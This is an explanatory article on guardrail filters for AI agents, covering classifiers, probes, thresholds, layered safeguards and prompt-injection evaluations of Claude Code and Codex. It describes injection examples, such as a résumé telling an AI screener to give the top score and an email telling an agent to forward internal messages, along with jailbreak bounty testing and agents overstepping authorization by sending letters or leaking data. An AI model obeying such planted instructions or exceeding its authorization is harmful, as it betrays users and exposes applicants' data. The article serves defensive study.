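# Guardrail filters for AI agents: screening inputs, outputs and actions for harm and unfair decisions

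## What guardrail filters are and where they sit in an agent

A guardrail filter is a check outside an AI agent that can pass, change, block or escalate the agent's inputs, outputs or planned actions. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing tools and acting on their results. Some filters are short lists of fixed rules, and others are safety classifiers, which are models that check whether a piece of text breaks a written policy.

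Developers use filters to catch dangerous or hateful text, leaks of private data, and instructions that an outsider has hidden in a document. They also use them to catch the agent's own errors, which can do more harm than a chatbot's. A chatbot can replace a bad sentence, but Yang (2026) points out in *AgentTrust* that trying again does not undo a wrong deletion or an exposed password. Unfair decisions are harder to catch because most filters examine one item at a time, and an agent can treat one group of people worse than another without any single decision looking wrong.

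### The agent loop

Suppose a company uses an agent to recruit accountants. The agent reads applications, scores them, and sends each applicant either an invitation to interview or a rejection. Similar products are already on sale. Workday markets agents that engage, screen and schedule candidates. MangoApps has an agent that scores résumés on technical fit, experience, education and "cultural fit", then sends emails on its own, with a configurable approval step for rejections and offer letters.

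One run of the recruiting agent goes like this:

1. A recruiter makes a request: screen this week's applications and write to the candidates. The program that hosts the agent combines the request with standing instructions and a list of available tools.
2. The model receives all of this and produces either a final answer or a tool call. A tool call is a request to run a command, send a message, change a record or do anything else outside the model's own text.
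3. Here the model produces a tool call for the first application. The host program, rather than the model, opens the file.
4. The tool result, in this case the text of the application, joins everything the model has received so far.
5. The model takes its next step with the longer text in front of it. It may record a score, send a letter or open another application, and each of these is a new tool call.
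6. When the model produces a message with no tool call in it, the loop ends and the recruiter gets a final answer, perhaps that the agent has screened 40 applications and invited nine people.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the same cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and notes that an agent's output includes more than its final message, because its tool calls change the environment. For the recruiting agent, the 40 letters are the output that matters, since the final message only summarizes them and could be wrong.

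Agent runs vary a lot in length. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes a small repair job in which an agent runs some failing tests, reads two files, makes an edit, reruns the tests and reports, all in four turns. Larger tasks can chain dozens of tool calls. In every case, Anthropic lets developers insert code between the model's request for a tool and the tool's execution to intercept, modify or block the call.

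### Four places for a filter

A filter can screen the user's request, the tool results, the proposed action, or the text written for a reader. Microsoft supports filters at these four points in Foundry, its platform for building agents, and calls them user input, tool response, tool call and output. *MAS-Guard* (2026), a research system, covers the same four and adds a check on the registration of new tools. A separate Microsoft specification lists eight points, including the agent's startup and shutdown and the moments just before and after each model call.

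In the recruiting agent, the four filters would stop different things. A hiring manager might type an instruction to discard every applicant over fifty, and a filter on requests could block it before it reaches the model. A résumé might contain a hidden instruction for any AI screener to award the top score. This is a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in material the agent reads and meant to turn it from its user's task. A filter on tool results could catch the instruction without discarding the résumé. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the filter at this point adds a warning to suspicious material and then passes it along, according to the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

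An agent can also cause trouble while trying to help. Suppose the recruiter asks for draft rejection letters, and the agent proposes to send them. This is an overeager action, meaning one that serves the user's goal but goes beyond what the user authorized. An action check, a filter that judges a tool call before it runs, could stop the agent from sending the letters. If a letter mentioned the applicant's pregnancy, a filter on text for readers could block the letter or remove the sentence.

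Developers can easily put the filter on outgoing text in the wrong place. A filter that checks only the final answer misses the letter, because the agent sends it through a tool call in the middle of the run. Microsoft documents a similar gap. If a developer turns on violence detection for an agent's user input and output but not for its tool calls and responses, the filter does not scan what the agent sends to its tools or gets back from them. OpenAI warns in *Guardrails and human review* that in systems of several cooperating agents, output guardrails run only for the agent that produces the final output. It recommends putting the check next to the tool that causes the side effect.

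A guardrail can have more than two possible verdicts. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), a guardrail receives the agent's plan, the proposed tool call and its arguments, then passes the call, blocks it, or returns corrective feedback so the agent can try again. If the agent uses up its retries, the guardrail permanently blocks the call and forwards the whole history to a person. Yang's system has four verdicts (allow, warn, block and review) and falls back to review when one of its components fails.

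### An unfair pattern with no bad case in it

Suppose the recruiting agent screens 400 applications over ten weeks, 200 from men and 200 from women with similar qualifications. It invites 60 of the men and 36 of the women. The selection rate, the share of a group that receives the favorable decision, is 30% for men and 18% for women.

None of the four filters had anything to stop, because the recruiter's request was proper, the résumés contained no hidden instructions, the agent had authority to send every letter, and all 164 rejections sent to women were courteous. Equal invitation rates would have required 24 more invitations to women, but no single file shows which women should have received them.

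Filter policies tend not to cover unfair decisions. The policy in *Llama Guard* by Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), an early safety classifier for chatbots, covers statements that advocate discrimination, but not a politely worded rejection, even if the decision is unfair. Microsoft's list of risks for Foundry includes hate, self-harm, prompt attacks and private data, but not unequal outcomes across many decisions. Finding unequal outcomes requires comparing groups, and a difference between groups does not by itself establish the cause.

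### Refusals, permissions and sandboxes

Filters work alongside other controls, such as training models to refuse some requests. A trained model may decline to write a demeaning letter even without a filter. But the refusal comes from the same model that does the recruiting, so whatever misleads that model can also weaken the refusal. A filter runs separately, and Yang argues for such external checks because they need no retraining of the agent and catch mistakes that a trained model still makes. If the filter is itself a language model, however, the same deceptive material may well mislead it too.

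Permissions and sandboxes are fixed limits. Permission rules list the tools an agent may use, and a sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and programs the agent can reach. OpenAI's *Sandbox* distinguishes this technical boundary from the approval policy, which determines when the agent must stop and ask before crossing it. Anthropic makes much the same distinction between asking before an action and limiting what the action can reach once it runs.

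Fixed limits are dependable because they require no judgment about meaning. If the recruiting agent has no access to the applicant database's delete function, it cannot delete applicants' records. But the agent needs email to do its job, and permission to send email allows cruel letters as well as kind ones. In a more serious example from Yang, an agent leaks a customer database over a network connection that its sandbox allows, so it never leaves the sandbox. To stop the leak, a filter has to judge what the action means, and the filter's errors come from that judgment.

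Human review is a further control, in which a person examines a proposed action and can change or stop it. In OpenAI's design, the run pauses before a sensitive step such as cancelling an order, saves its state, and resumes from the same point after someone approves or rejects the step. A filter can select which actions a person reviews.

A filter also checks only what passes through the point where it is placed. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 paths by which an agent's decision can affect a computer system. According to its analysis, five of them escape every type of control considered except one inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. One of these five is a job that the agent gives to a scheduler to run later. The count of five rests mostly on reasoning about system designs, because the test workload exercised only four of the 15 paths.

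### From web comments to agent actions

Guardrail filters grew out of tools for moderating web posts. Jigsaw, a Google incubator, built Perspective API to help websites reduce toxic comments, and by June 2023 Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had used it to evaluate the output of their language models (Tech Brew, *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer*, 2023). The service will close at the end of 2026. Inan and colleagues objected that no such moderation tool distinguished the risk in a user's request from the risk in a chatbot's reply, and that each enforced one fixed policy. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) adds that these tools could not handle long, complex conversations. Llama Guard, which Meta released in December 2023, used a language model as the classifier, with the policy as part of its input and separate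 instructions for requests and replies. Agents require more than text screening because the arguments and effects of their tool calls need checking too, according to the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026). Anthropic introduced an action check for Claude Code, called auto mode, as a research preview on March 24, 2026, and opened it to all users on July 10 (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). From August 14 it was the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, and in late October Anthropic began extending that default to most of its Claude apps (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Codex has an optional counterpart, OpenAI's *Auto-review*, in which a separate reviewer agent approves steps outside the sandbox in place of the user.

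### False positives and misses

A filter can go wrong by stopping something harmless or by letting something harmful through. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it blocks. The miss rate, which many papers call the false negative rate, is the share of harmful items that it lets through. Anthropic published both for auto mode before the wider release, and its percentages translate into roughly these counts:

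| Actions tested | Total | Blocked | Let through | Error rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Ordinary tool calls by employees, counted as harmless | 10,000 | 40 | 9,960 | False positive rate 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | 43 | 9 | Miss rate 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 943 | 57 | Miss rate 5.7% |

The two rates have different denominators, so a filter can have a tiny false positive rate and still have a high miss rate. The middle row also rests on only 52 cases, nine of which were misses, so a standard 95% interval for the true miss rate runs from about 9% to 30%.

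Many filters compute a score and block or escalate anything above a threshold. Lowering the threshold usually catches more harm but also produces more false positives, which stop harmless work.

The chance that a blocked action is actually harmful depends on how common harmful actions are, as well as on the filter's miss rate and false positive rate. If 10 of every 10,000 actions are harmful, a filter with a 17% miss rate and a 0.4% false positive rate would block about eight harmful actions and 40 harmless ones, so about five in six blocks would be mistakes.

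Calculating both rates also requires someone to label each item as harmful or harmless. Nobody can label the 24 missing invitations by reading the letters one at a time, so a filter could score perfectly on letters and tool calls while the recruiting agent kept inviting 30% of the men and 18% of the women.

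## How a safety classifier reaches a verdict

A safety classifier assigns a message a score and compares that score with a threshold. In most current classifiers, the score comes from a language model trained to predict whether the text breaks the policy.

### One message, from policy to verdict

Suppose a hiring manager tells the recruiting agent to reject every applicant over fifty. A classifier like Llama Guard, placed on user requests, would handle the message like this:

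1. The developer supplies a policy, a numbered list of harms with a plain description of each. Llama Guard's first category, violence and hate, includes statements that advocate discrimination based on sensitive personal characteristics. Its examples run from race to disability, but age is not among them.
2. A program pastes the policy into a template. The template also holds the conversation, an instruction to judge the user's message rather than the agent's, and the required format of the answer.
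3. The model reads the filled template and gives a raw score to every token it could write next. Llama Guard's answer has to begin with "safe" or "unsafe", and each of those words is a single token.
4. The program converts the two raw scores into a probability. If z_u is the raw score for "unsafe" and z_s the one for "safe", then p = 1 / (1 + e^−(z_u − z_s)), ignoring all other tokens. Suppose "unsafe" leads by 0.5. Then p = 0.62.
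5. The program compares p with the threshold. A threshold of 0.5 blocks the instruction, and a threshold of 0.8 lets it through to the agent.

If the model writes its full answer, a second line gives the violated category. The score depends only on the probability of the first token, so a yes-or-no verdict takes one pass through the model.

I chose a middling score for this message because the policy does not mention age. Adding the word "age" to the first category should raise the score without retraining, provided the model applies the policy it is given rather than one it memorized. To train for this, Inan and colleagues removed categories that the text did not violate from the policy in some examples. In others, they removed every category that the text did violate and changed the correct answer to "safe", so the same text was unsafe under one policy and safe under another.

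### Four designs

Llama Guard is one of several models tuned to a fixed list of harms. A developer can give it a different list in the prompt, add two to four examples per category, or tune it again. Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba's Qwen team, has nine categories and adds a third label to "safe" and "unsafe": "controversial", for content whose harm depends on context. The filter treats controversial content as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode.

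The choice of mode greatly affects a classifier's score, and the better mode varies by test. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives F1 scores, which combine misses and false alarms, with 100 being perfect. On ToxicChat, a set of real user messages, the largest version of the model scores 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On Aegis, another safety test, it scores 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. The model's headline average of 90.0 uses the better mode for each test. A developer has to pick a mode without knowing the correct labels, so the average somewhat overstates the performance they can expect.

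A list of harmful topics also works poorly for judging tool calls. *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested guard models on single steps taken by agents. When the user's request was itself harmful, Llama Guard 3 caught 81% of the unsafe steps and Qwen3Guard caught 85%. When the harm came from a prompt injection, they caught 22% and 2%. Actions such as sending an email or moving money aren't on any list of harms, and they become harmful only because the user never asked for them. Qwen3-8B, a general model from the family Qwen3Guard is based on, caught 92% of the same injected steps, though its accuracy implies that it also flagged about a quarter of the safe ones.

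Other models reason over a policy supplied at run time. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard receives the developer's own policy with each item and works through it before giving a verdict, so the developer can change the policy by editing a document. Writing out this reasoning is slower than producing a single token, but it gives people an explanation they can check, which a probability alone does not.

Small encoders are the older option and take less compute to run. An encoder reads the whole text in one pass and outputs only a probability for each category. The highest probability can serve as the overall score. Since the policy is not part of the input, adding a category requires new labeled examples and more training. Inan and colleagues thought the small size of these models limited their ability, but it also makes them practical to run on every message.

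A probe works from the numbers that the main model computes internally as it processes text, known as its activations. In the terms of *PGuard* (2026), this makes it a native guard, whereas a separate safety model is an external one. The simplest probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds the results, and squeezes the total into a probability:

p = σ(W·a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, W the weights, b a constant, and σ the function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Because the main model has already computed the activations, a probe adds almost no computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model with a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier. The probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token and the classifier about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

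A probe works only with the model it was built for, and developers who rent a model through an online service usually cannot see the activations a probe needs. Updating the model can also raise a probe's false positive rate. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts and then replaced the main model with a newer version. The false positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons, and in the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The probes still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones almost exactly as well as before, so a routine test of ranking would not have revealed the problem. Developers can fix this with little effort by running a stored set of harmless prompts through the new model and moving the threshold until the probe flags 1% of them again.

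| Design | What it reads | Cost of a verdict | How its policy changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model tuned to a fixed harm list (Llama Guard, Qwen3Guard) | Policy and conversation | One pass through a model of about 0.6 to 12 billion parameters | Edit the prompt, add examples or tune again |
| Model that reasons over a supplied policy (gpt-oss-safeguard) | Policy and conversation | A stretch of written reasoning from a larger model | Edit the policy |
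| Small encoder | The text alone | One pass through a much smaller model | Label new examples and retrain |
| Probe | The main model's activations | Close to nothing | Label new examples and retrain; check the threshold after every model update |

### Where the training data comes from

A classifier learns its policy largely from examples, so it filters poorly the kinds of harm those examples don't cover. Llama Guard's developers started with 13,997 pairs of prompts and responses, which Meta's in-house testers labeled by hand. The pairs included 3,915 prompts about criminal planning but only 89 about suicide and self-harm.

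Qwen3Guard's developers trained it on more than 1.19 million samples, many of them written and labeled by other language models. To keep the classifier from reacting to wording alone, they paired unsafe requests with similarly worded safe ones, such as requests to make a bomb and to make a cake. They also found that doubling the share of safe examples made the classifier more permissive on borderline cases, so a change in the training data can loosen the policy the classifier applies even when the written policy stays the same.

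Anthropic built its Constitutional Classifiers to stop its models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a "constitution", a written list of forbidden and permitted topics. For chemical weapons, for example, the list forbids purifying restricted chemicals but permits high-school chemistry and the properties of household products. The permitted topics are included to limit false positives on ordinary science.

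A language model without the usual safety training then wrote questions on all these topics, with both harmful and harmless answers. Anthropic translated and paraphrased these examples, added simulated attacks, and included ordinary harmless text from contractors. It used this data to tune two classifiers, one for users' messages and one for the model's replies.

The classifier for replies estimates at every token how likely the complete reply is to be harmful, and it stops the reply once the estimate passes the threshold. Early detection matters because the user may already have read the words that came before the stop.

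Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the safeguards on most questions in a field. After an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts, nobody had obtained answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. One apparent success was due to a software fault. The classifier had correctly flagged the reply, but the surrounding program could still send the user up to 128 more tokens.

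That early version refused far too many harmless requests to be practical. Sharma and colleagues then trained a later version, which refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The long human test used the early version, not the later one with the low refusal rate.

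### The 2026 successor

Further testing showed that judging a reply without its question was a weakness, because a harmful reply can look innocent on its own. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with one that evaluates the question and reply together. This improved detection but used 50% more compute, so they added a lighter first stage that passes only suspicious exchanges to the full classifier.

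The first stage of the final system is a probe trained on labels that describe whole exchanges. These labels cause a problem at the start of a reply, because two replies can open with the same harmless paragraph before only one turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe toward a 50% probability of harm throughout the shared opening. The developers instead gave the most weight to the points where the probe is most confident of harm, so a harmless opening counts for little. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens to keep one odd word from triggering an alarm.

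When the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate classifier reads the exchange, and the system combines their raw scores:

z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

In a shadow deployment on real traffic during the month ending January 1, 2026, the system recorded its verdicts without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05% for refusal.

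| System | Classifier cost (older system = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Attack attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, no probe | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

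The clearest gain is the lower cost. The new system costs 3.5% as much to run as the older one. If the older system still added about 24% to the cost of running the main model, the new one would add a little under 1%.

The other gains are less certain. The refusal rate fell from 0.38% in the 2025 publication to 0.05% in the new system, but Anthropic's rebuilt version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%. The new system also refused slightly more than the two intermediate ones. Its low rate of serious weaknesses is based on only one found in 198,000 attempts. A standard 95% interval around that rate runs from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand attempts, which includes the older system's 0.019.

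No tester found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing. With substantial effort, experts outside the bounty program did find some for the two-stage system without a probe. Harmless scientific requests triggered the probe more often than they triggered the separate classifiers, so researchers may face more false positives than the 0.05% average suggests.

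### How current guard models compare

Comparisons of guard models usually report F1. It combines precision, the share of flagged items that really are harmful, with recall, the share of harmful items that the model flags: F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, tested 18 guard models on prompts in English and Chinese, on replies, and on the reasoning that models wrote before replying. Five of the models scored as follows:

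| Guard model | Prompts | Reasoning | Final replies |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 66.5 | 50.7 | 62.9 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 87.0 | 79.6 | 81.4 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 88.4 | 75.7 | 83.6 |
| PolyGuard (8B) | 91.2 | 82.6 | 84.2 |
| YuFeng-XGuard (8B) | 88.3 | 84.3 | 86.1 |

I would not read much into gaps of two or three points, because three language models supplied most of the "correct" labels by majority vote. The unsafe prompts also came from S-Eval, a collection that shares several authors with YuFeng-XGuard, which may have favored that model. The gap between Llama Guard 4 and the rest is too large for these problems to explain. gpt-oss-safeguard was the best of four models at naming the type of harm in a prompt, with a score of 62. But its explanations shared few words with the passages that justified the verdict, scoring only about 10 to 13 out of 100 on overlap.

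Models with similar F1 scores can make opposite mistakes. Wu and colleagues found that gpt-oss-safeguard and Llama Guard 4 leaned toward misses, while Google's ShieldGemma models leaned heavily toward false positives. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly the reverse for ShieldGemma. The smallest ShieldGemma model correctly passed 97.5% of harmless prompts containing alarming words, such as a question about killing a mosquito, and its low F1 scores elsewhere suggest misses. Developers have to test a guard on their own traffic, with their own policy and threshold, to learn which way it leans.

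Lek and colleagues also tested their own guard, LLaDA-Guard, which compares how well the labels "safe" and "unsafe" explain the words of a message. It had the best average F1, 84.9, just ahead of WildGuard at 84.8, with Qwen3Guard at 82.8. Qwen3Guard was better at ranking harmful items above harmless ones, but it fell behind when all the guards had to use the same threshold of 0.5.

Vendors' figures need the same caution, but one comparison shows that guards with similar F1 scores can differ widely in how many harmless prompts they flag. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026) report in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token* that their company's guard comes within one F1 point of the strongest open model while flagging fewer than half as many harmless prompts.

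### Setting the threshold

The right threshold depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let p be the probability that a message is harmful, C_block the cost of blocking a harmless message, and C_miss the cost of letting a harmful one through. Assume that correct decisions cost nothing. Blocking then costs (1 − p) × C_block on average, and passing costs p × C_miss. Blocking is the cheaper choice when

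(1 − p) × C_block < p × C_miss

Solving for p gives the blocking threshold:

p* = C_block / (C_block + C_miss)

The blocking threshold p* is 0.5 when a wrong block and a missed harm are equally bad. Suppose instead that a wrongly blocked email wastes five minutes of a recruiter's time and a leaked applicant file takes eight hours to deal with. Then p* = 5 / (5 + 480), or about 1%, and the filter should block any email with more than a 1% chance of being a leak.

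A third choice is to send the email to a human reviewer. If a check takes two minutes and the reviewer is always right, review loses less time on average than passing the email when p is above 2/480, or 0.4%, and less than blocking it when p is below 1 − 2/5, or 60%. Under those assumptions, most doubtful emails would go to a person, although real reviewers make mistakes.

The formula works only if the scores are calibrated, so that, for example, about 30% of messages scored 0.3 are harmful. Many guard models rank messages well but are badly calibrated. Lek and colleagues measured calibration by grouping predictions by confidence, comparing each group's average confidence with the share of its predictions that were correct, and averaging the gaps. The average gap was 0.138 for Qwen3Guard and 0.088 for LLaDA-Guard, so neither model's scores are nearly precise enough for a threshold of 0.01.

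A score can also be wrong in use even if it was well calibrated in testing. Suppose half the test messages were harmful, and a score of 0.9 meant a 90% chance of harm, or odds of 9 to 1. If only one message in 1,000 is harmful in real traffic, and everything else stays the same, the odds fall to 9 to 999 and the probability to about 0.9%. Given how the recruiter weighs the two kinds of error, the filter should let that message through.

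For these reasons many developers first set a limit on false positives, then catch as many harmful items as that limit allows. The vendor evaluation *Gate AI* (2026) shows the trade-off for one model at two thresholds. At 0.5, the model blocked 4.2% of harmless items and missed 1.1% of harmful ones. At a threshold set for a stricter limit on false positives, it blocked 1.0% of harmless items and missed 4.6% of harmful ones. In 10,000 messages with 10 harmful ones, switching to the stricter limit would prevent about 320 wrong blocks and add about a third of a miss. The switch is worth making unless a miss is more than about 900 times as harmful as a wrong block.

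### When harm is rare

When harm is rare, most of a filter's alarms can be false. Suppose 10 of 10,000 messages are harmful. A filter that catches 90% of the harmful messages and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones raises about 109 alarms, of which nine are real.

The same filter looks very different when harm is common:

| Harmful messages in 10,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | F1 |
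|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 9 | 100 | 8% | 15 |
| 100 | 90 | 99 | 48% | 62 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 90 | 91% | 90 |
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 50 | 99% | 94 |

Public tests tend to resemble the bottom row. In the collection that Wu and colleagues built, 57% of prompts are unsafe. A filter with an F1 of 94 on such a test could still overwhelm a reviewer with false alarms at a company where almost every message is harmless.

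Catching more of the harmful messages would barely increase the share of alarms that are real. A filter that caught all 10 would still produce about 100 false alarms. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would leave about 10 false alarms, and nearly half of all alarms would be real. Anthropic's two-stage design avoids part of the problem, since most of the first stage's false alarms use only a little computing and never reach a person or block a user. The action checks in some agents use two stages for the same reason.

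### Two filters are not always twice as good

Two filters that each miss 10% of harmful messages will together miss 1% (0.1 × 0.1) only if their errors are independent, meaning that the second filter misses 10% of the harmful messages that got past the first. If both filters miss exactly the same messages, the pair still misses 10%.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula for filters with miss rates p₁ and p₂:

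joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The correlation ρ measures how much the two filters' misses overlap. If each filter misses 10%, the formula gives a joint miss rate of 0.01 + 0.09ρ. A correlation of 0.4 makes this 4.6%, more than four times the 1% expected if the misses were independent.

Accident researchers compare layers of protection to slices of Swiss cheese, where a hole in one slice usually has solid cheese behind it. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) applies this model to AI safety and examines what happens when the holes line up, as they often do in filters. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that seven safeguards stacked around a chatbot did not fail independently. Much of the overlap seemed to occur because some requests were easier to get past any defense.

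Agent actions show the same problem, along with a partial remedy. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested combinations of filters on 560 actions that they should have stopped:

| Pair of filters | Missed by each alone | Expected if independent | Missed by both |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Two language models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and one language model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

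The rules match patterns in the text of an action without understanding it, so they tend to fail on different cases from a language model. The tests also favored the rules, because one of the three collections of test cases had been used to tune them and the developers had patched them after failures on another. On the third collection, from areas the rules did not target, they missed 52.9%. None of the tests involved anyone trying to get around the filters, and an attacker who knew the rules could avoid them all.

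Pairing a probe with a separate classifier makes sense for the same reason. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a classifier agreed less closely in their scores than two separate classifiers did, even though all were trained on the same kind of data. The probe and classifier together also stopped more attacks than the two classifiers together.

False positives add up as filters accumulate. If either of two filters can block a message, and each wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones independently, together they block almost 2%. A new filter is therefore worth adding only if it catches something the others miss, and its accuracy when tested alone predicts this poorly. When Yang added extra rules for cloud services to the rule layer, that layer's miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting referrals to a person as misses. When the layer ran behind three language models, the extra rules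 caught nothing beyond what the original rules caught.

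## Screening text on the way in and out

An instruction that is legitimate in a user's request can be an attack in a tool result. For example, a recruiter may tell the agent to put an applicant at the top of the list, but the applicant may not do so through a résumé. A filter on requests therefore checks for things no user should ask for, while a filter on tool results must also catch ordinary instructions from people who aren't authorized to give them.

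### Instructions from the wrong source

In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a report on tests of that model, Anthropic gives an example in which a user asks an agent to summarize an inbox, and hidden text in one email tells the agent to forward a month of internal messages. The attacker doesn't need to choose a victim. If a thousand people's agents read the email, a success rate of 0.1% still produces about one leak.

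Resisting injected instructions and refusing harmful requests are separate skills, and a model can improve at one without the other. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat Claude Opus 5 on every prompt injection test, but refused malicious requests from users least often of the models compared.

A filter can't treat every instruction in a tool result as an attack, because agents get much of their guidance from documents. The recruiting agent learns which qualifications to look for from a job description, and a coding agent learns how to run the tests from a software project's notes. "Send the completed form to payroll" is useful to an agent filling in that form, but would be suspicious in a résumé.

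It is harder to tell where an instruction came from when one agent gives work to another. Anthropic found that any task can look fully authorized to the second agent, because it arrives where a user's message would normally be. Claude Code therefore checks the task when the first agent hands it over. It checks again when the second agent finishes, in case something that agent read diverted it from the task.

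### Block, redact or warn

A filter that finds a suspicious passage can block the whole document, redact the passage, or let everything through with a warning to the agent. Blocking gives the most protection but loses the most information. Suppose a security specialist applies for a job with a résumé that describes past work on prompt injection and includes an example. A filter that blocks the résumé removes a qualified applicant from consideration.

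Redaction keeps the rest of the résumé, but the filter has to find where the suspicious passage starts and ends. It may leave part of the instruction in, or cut so much that the agent scores the applicant on an incomplete record, possibly with no sign that anything is missing.

Claude Code uses a probe to scan tool results before the agent reads them, including files, web pages, command output and responses from outside services. If the text resembles an attempt to take over the agent, the probe adds an instruction to treat the material as suspect and follow what the user actually asked for. Claude Code also adds a security warning to suspicious results from a second agent instead of discarding them.

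The advantage of a warning is that a false alarm costs very little, so the filter can warn at much lower scores than it could block. Its weakness is that the agent may follow the injected instruction anyway. Suppose a successful injection costs 480 minutes of work, a wrongly blocked document costs 10, and a needless warning costs 0.1. Suppose also that a warning stops 80% of the injections that would otherwise succeed. If p is the probability that the document contains such an injection, the average costs in minutes are:

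- pass: 480p
- warn: 0.1(1 − p) + 96p
- block: 10(1 − p)

Passing is best when p is below about 0.03%, warning is best from there to about 9%, and blocking is best above that. If warnings worked less often, the range where warning is best would shrink from both ends.

Microsoft also tries to limit the damage from injections that detectors miss. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, the company isolates untrusted input with a technique called spotlighting and has developed a system called FIDES that controls how information flows through an agent. Information flow control labels data by its source and restricts what data with that label can affect. In the recruiting agent, such a rule could let the text of a résumé influence an applicant's score but never where an email is sent. The rule would hold however innocent the résumé sounded, but it would also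 stop the agent from replying to a new address the applicant had legitimately supplied.

### The Trajectory Labs evaluation

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code and Codex against prompt injection, using the versions available on July 17, 2026. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios, kept them from Anthropic, and ran each one 10 times, for 720 attempts. In real use, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm such as leaked data, financial fraud or stolen login details.

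| Product and model | Attacks that succeeded with the action check | Attacks that succeeded without it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0.09% on average |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% | 19.03% |

The zero success rate against Claude Code is weak evidence that its filters work, because the models resisted nearly all the attacks without them. If the 0.09% average covers the same three models, only about two of 2,160 attempts were left for the probe and the action check to stop. The Codex result is better evidence that a filter helps, although more attacks succeeded. Its action check, Auto-review, cut successful attacks from about 137 in 720 to about 42, or by roughly 70%.

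The true rate could also still be above zero despite zero successes in 720 attempts. If the attempts were independent, a standard 95% interval runs up to about 0.5%. But ten runs of one scenario are probably much alike, and counting each scenario only once raises the upper limit to about 5%.

The comparison between the two products also has problems. Trajectory Labs developed the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not among those reported, so the attacks may have suited some of the tested models better than others. It also used its own browser connection for both products, which left out the safeguards in Anthropic's and OpenAI's browser extensions. The OpenAI model did worst on browser tasks. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about prompt injection, asked for more independent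 confirmation and doubted that any version of auto mode could catch harmful software whose installation looked like a routine part of the job.

The filters made a much bigger difference in tests where the agent's model was easier to mislead. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports browser tests with 129 scenarios, each run 10 times. Attacks on the older Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 31.5% of the time without safeguards and once in 1,290 attempts with auto mode. In a later set of 110 scenarios, Anthropic counted 29 successful attacks on Fable 5.1 without safeguards and none with auto mode. Auto mode combines the probe with an action check, so the probe's contribution can't be determined from either test.

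### What the probe adds by itself

Attackers who adapt to a filter succeed more often than fixed tests suggest. For that reason Anthropic also uses an automated attacker built by the security company Gray Swan, which trained it on the same 40 coding scenarios used in the test. The attacker gets 200 attempts at each scenario, far more than most real attackers could make unnoticed. The success rates are therefore useful for comparing the agent with and without its probe, and a poor guide to everyday risk:

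| Model | Success rate without the probe | Success rate with the probe | Reduction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.9% | 18.2% | 80% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.9% | 12.8% | 77% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.9% | 34.1% | 61% |
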